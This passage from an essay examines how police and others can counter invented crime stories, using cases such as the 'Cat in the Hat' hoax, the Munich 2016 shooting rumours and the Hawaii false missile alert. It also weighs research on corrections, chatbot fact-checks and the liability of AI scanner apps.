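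Some teenagers were frightened. Mathrubhumi relays a BBC interview with Skye, 16, who had watched the videos at a sleepover at three in the morning. Walking down her friend's driveway, she became so afraid that the Cat would jump out that she rang her mother to collect her. It's not clear that she believed the stalker was real, or that a garda statement would have helped, since people are also afraid after horror films they know are fiction.

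In late August the trend reached the United States and turned into threats. Children edited the clips to make the Cat appear near their own school, and some posts named pupils. Braun-Silva (2026), in *What to know about the viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend*, reports that police in Grand Junction, Colorado, sent extra officers to two schools on 28 August and found no credible threat. Three days later they took a 14-year-old into custody. In Hutchinson, Kansas, prosecutors charged a 15-year-old with two counts of criminal threat, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Turned the Cat in the Hat Into a Horror Threat* (2026). FOX 4's *Viral ‘Cat in the Hat’ trend sparks school safety concerns in Texas* reports more than ten juvenile arrests nationwide.

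None of this shows that the Wexford denial failed. The gardaí were trying to reassure people in Wexford, not people abroad. Nobody seems to have asked how many people in Wexford were still locking their doors on 21 August, so it is hard to judge whether the denial worked. It clearly didn't stop the meme, but most of the people spreading the meme knew the story was false.

A denial can also stop being true, because someone may act out a story once it is famous enough, as people did in the "killer clown" craze of 2016. By mid-September, *Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' trend targets schools* (Miller, 2026) was reporting an allegation that a costumed figure had chased a teenage girl. To be believed the next time, police would do better to say what they have checked than to promise that no such person exists.

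### Rumours of more gunmen in Munich

The police in Munich had a much harder job on 22 July 2016, because false reports of attacks spread alongside a real one. An 18-year-old shot nine people dead at a shopping centre and then killed himself. According to *Successful Practices for Using Social Media by Police Departments* (Akkaya, Fedorowicz and Krcmar, 2019), the alarm came at 5:52 p.m., after most of the social media team had gone home. The spokesman's phone battery was dead, and he learned of the attack from his 11-year-old daughter, who had heard about it on the radio. The police posted their first warning 43 minutes after the alarm. By then, thousands of people had seen pictures and videos on WhatsApp.

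People reported 73 shootings in different parts of the city that evening, though there was only one scene. The Local, an English-language news site, reports about 4,300 emergency calls between six o'clock and midnight, or one every five seconds. According to an explanation relayed by the site, the rumour of three gunmen arose because witnesses saw two plainclothes officers draw their weapons and run towards the attacker, and took all three for attackers.

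The police passed on some of these errors themselves. They tweeted that there might be three attackers with long guns, and at 8:42 p.m. they announced an "acute terror situation". In TIME's *Munich Police Face Questions Over False Tweets During Shooting* (2016), police spokesman Marcus da Gloria Martins concedes that this may have spread panic but says the police could not spend hours checking while people were in danger. They also had the recent example of the Cologne police, who had made the opposite mistake by describing New Year's Eve as "jolly" after hundreds of robberies and sexual assaults. The Cologne police chief lost his job over it.

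At 9:25 p.m. the Munich police tweeted that crime scenes other than the real one "still cannot be confirmed". This was weaker than a denial, but it was all they knew, because they couldn't rule out 73 reported shootings without sending someone to each address. In a quiet town with one invented killing, an officer can drive to the supposed scene in ten minutes and check, so police there can usually respond both quickly and definitely.

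Munich's police won awards for how they communicated that night, and their Twitter following grew from about 79,000 to 197,000 by the next day. Akkaya and colleagues take the growth as a likely sign that people saw the police as a timely and accurate source, but people may simply have wanted news. Their account rests largely on interviews with two police managers and on articles quoting the force. Nobody measured whether the 9:25 tweet calmed anyone. The new followers were still useful because they would receive the next denial directly.

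The volume of messages also limits how quickly police can respond. The team was getting about 100 messages a minute and needed almost two weeks to answer them all. A resident who writes to ask whether a shooting is real won't get a personal reply during a panic.

### Trust matters more than expertise

Police know better than almost anyone whether a killing took place, but people's acceptance of a police denial may depend more on whether they trust the police. In 2013 Guillory and Geraci gave participants a story about a politician accused of taking bribes and varied who corrected it. Corrections from trustworthy sources reduced participants' reliance on the accusation, but a source's expertise made no clear difference.

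*Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) reports two experiments that tested this again. As before, a source's trustworthiness made its corrections more effective, but its expertise did not. Corrections from untrustworthy sources had no effect. Participants who believed a correction relied less on the false information afterwards, but a substantial part of its influence remained even when they rated the correction as highly credible.

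This suggests, as did the example with Bayes' rule, that a police statement denying an invented killing will not persuade the residents who most suspect a cover-up. Having a more senior officer sign it or mentioning the detectives' years of experience would not help. But expertise in these experiments meant general knowledge of a subject. A shopkeeper who was behind the counter all evening has no expertise in homicide but still knows that nobody died at the door. People may respond differently to that kind of knowledge, which the experiments did not test.

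Where people distrust the police, someone else could deny the story. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Berinsky found that belief in a false claim about Barack Obama's health law fell most when a Republican politician rejected it, since Republicans had nothing to gain by doing so. The local equivalent might be the shopkeeper or a critic of the police who has visited the scene. The website that published the story would also be suitable, because retracting it goes against the website's own interest. But these sources are not always willing or available, and finding one takes time, during which the story spreads.

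Many people who see the story will ask a chatbot whether it is true. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans political headlines, some with accuracy judgements from ChatGPT. ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but on average its judgements did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people did. Participants believed false headlines more when ChatGPT's judgement was uncertain.

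That last result is worrying for false reports of local crime. If no newspaper has written about a killing because it never happened, a chatbot might accurately answer that it can't confirm or rule it out, and the reader might take that as a reason to believe the story. The model in the experiment is very old, and a current one that can search the web may find the police statement, but it may also find the fabricated story.

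Chatbots sometimes present fakes as real. In 2025 the news agency AFP investigated a picture that seemed to show a Filipino politician, wanted over a corruption scandal, in Portugal. Google's AI search tool had told people who asked that the picture was real, though Google's own AI had generated it. After the attack at Bondi Beach that December, Grok repeated a story that gave an invented name for the bystander who had disarmed a gunman. The story came from what looked like an AI-written news site.

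### Saying more, sooner

British police have changed their practice since the Southport riots. In a May 2025 report, the police inspectorate found that forces had not kept up with how fast false claims spread online and had done too little to counter them. On 13 August 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council and the College of Policing issued interim guidance that encourages forces to consider disclosing a suspect's ethnicity and nationality when they charge someone in a high-profile case. The guidance lists rumours that threaten public safety as one reason to disclose, but leaves the decision to each force.

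The guidance would not have ended the rumours in Southport on the first evening, because it applies once a suspect is charged and most rumours start before that. Forces can release details earlier. The morning after the knife attack on a train in Cambridgeshire in November 2025, British Transport Police described both arrested men as British and gave their ethnicity. This undercut claims about migrants. But police released one of the men the same day because he had nothing to do with the attack, so they had publicised an innocent man's nationality and ethnicity, though not his name.

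If police forces always announce quickly when a suspect is white and British, people will conclude from a delay that the suspect is not. Forces would then have to disclose these details every time, even when doing so is likely to bring a crowd to someone's home.

Rules that protect fair trials limit what the police can say. In England it can be contempt of court to publish something that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to a case, and a defence lawyer may use careless statements to argue that a jury can't be impartial. Details about a motive or a past conviction could cause that kind of prejudice, but a suspect's nationality alone is unlikely to.

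Almost none of this applies to a wholly invented crime, which police can deny as soon as they have checked that it didn't happen. The disclosure rules address false details about real crimes, so they do little for towns like Bridgeton.

### Sending the retraction where the alert went

The best-known test of sending a retraction to everyone who received the original alert was unplanned. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. The agency said on Twitter within about 15 minutes that there was no missile, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones. That correction ended the scare for many people.

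*This is not a drill* (Jones and Silver, 2020) analysed tweets by people in Hawaii before, during and after the false missile alert. Anxious language increased while the warning stood. Among people who had seemed calm beforehand, anxious language settled at a slightly higher level after the correction than before the alert. So the retraction may not have removed all the fear, even though it came from the agency that had made the mistake and reached the right phones. A missile is a far greater threat than a shooting across town, though, and tweets are only a rough measure of how people feel.

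A scanner app could do the same in seconds. The retraction would also come from the source of the error, and Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis suggests that such corrections work better. The case for requiring retractions is strong, mainly because they would take so little effort. But somebody has to notice the error first, and when nobody supervises the app, that happens only if users or the police complain.

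Police sometimes worry that a denial will spread the rumour to people who had missed it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested for this effect in three experiments with 1,718 people, reported in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* Overall, participants who learned of a false claim only through its correction were no more likely to believe it a week later than people who had never heard of it. The experiments measured belief, not fear, so a denial could still make some people uneasy. Sending the retraction only to phones that received the original alert would avoid the problem almost entirely.

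A single known place to check reports would help people who are already suspicious. In Full Fact's *Hoax posts about missing boy ‘Brandon Smith’ shared across England*, South Yorkshire Police explain that they post every missing-person appeal on one page of the photo site Flickr. Brandon wasn't on it, which was good evidence that the appeal was a hoax. This works only if the list is complete and up to date. If police take six hours to post a real shooting, its absence until then proves nothing, and residents who relied on the page could walk into danger. Few people are likely to know that their police force uses Flickr, either.

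Labels could reach people earlier than a denial. An alert that began with "unconfirmed, written by AI from police radio" would show the warning on the lock screen, where people see the alert. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much AI labels lower belief. If honest apps label their alerts and hoaxers don't, the hoaxes may also gain credibility. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate.

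### Money and liability

Cutting off advertising income should work best against people like the owner of True Crime Case Files, who made his living from invented murders. The money often comes from companies that don't know they are paying it. Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, found that companies using automated advertising platforms were about ten times as likely to appear on misinformation websites as those that did not. Many advertisers would presumably leave if they knew. But the researchers did not test whether sites close when advertisers leave, and the owner of True Crime Case Files moved to podcasts when he lost his YouTube channel. Cutting off income also would not have stopped the teenagers who made Cat in the Hat videos, because they mostly wanted attention.

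The law can punish someone who knowingly invents a crime. Britain's Online Safety Act makes it an offence to send a message you know is false, without a reasonable excuse, in order to cause more than trivial harm. During the August 2024 riots, a man in Derby pretended on a TikTok livestream that a far-right mob was chasing him, and a court jailed him for three months. The US Constitution protects many false statements, so prosecutors there usually need something more, such as a threat against a school or a false report to the police.

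Scanner apps are harder to hold responsible because their makers don't mean to deceive anyone. The Minnesota man who accuses CrimeRadar of defamation at least has a familiar kind of claim, since he says the app turned a routine call involving him into a sex crime. The company could point to its notice that AI writes the reports. A similar argument helped OpenAI in May 2025, when a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a false accusation by ChatGPT. The court ruled that way partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and partly because the journalist who saw the accusation hadn't believed it. Someone who gets a push alert may be in a different position, particularly if the warning appears only after they tap it.

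Even if he won, it would do little about invented killings, because defamation law protects identifiable people. The "local resident" whom NewsBreak reported dead in Bridgeton did not exist and so can't sue. American law doesn't let the town sue for damage to its reputation either. A rule that made app companies pay for the police time wasted on their false alerts would fit the harm better, but it would also give them a reason to delay or drop true alerts.

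Penalties aimed at individuals could also deter honest witnesses from speaking up. After the Munich attack, the police threatened people who started rumours with "a nasty surprise", and The Irish Times' *German police have launched a crackdown on social media* says the interior minister reminded the public that false reports which hinder police work are an offence. Most of the people who reported the 73 shootings had probably misunderstood something they heard or saw. The father in Wexford may also have believed everything he posted. A parent whose child sees a stranger at the window should not have to worry that reporting it is a crime.
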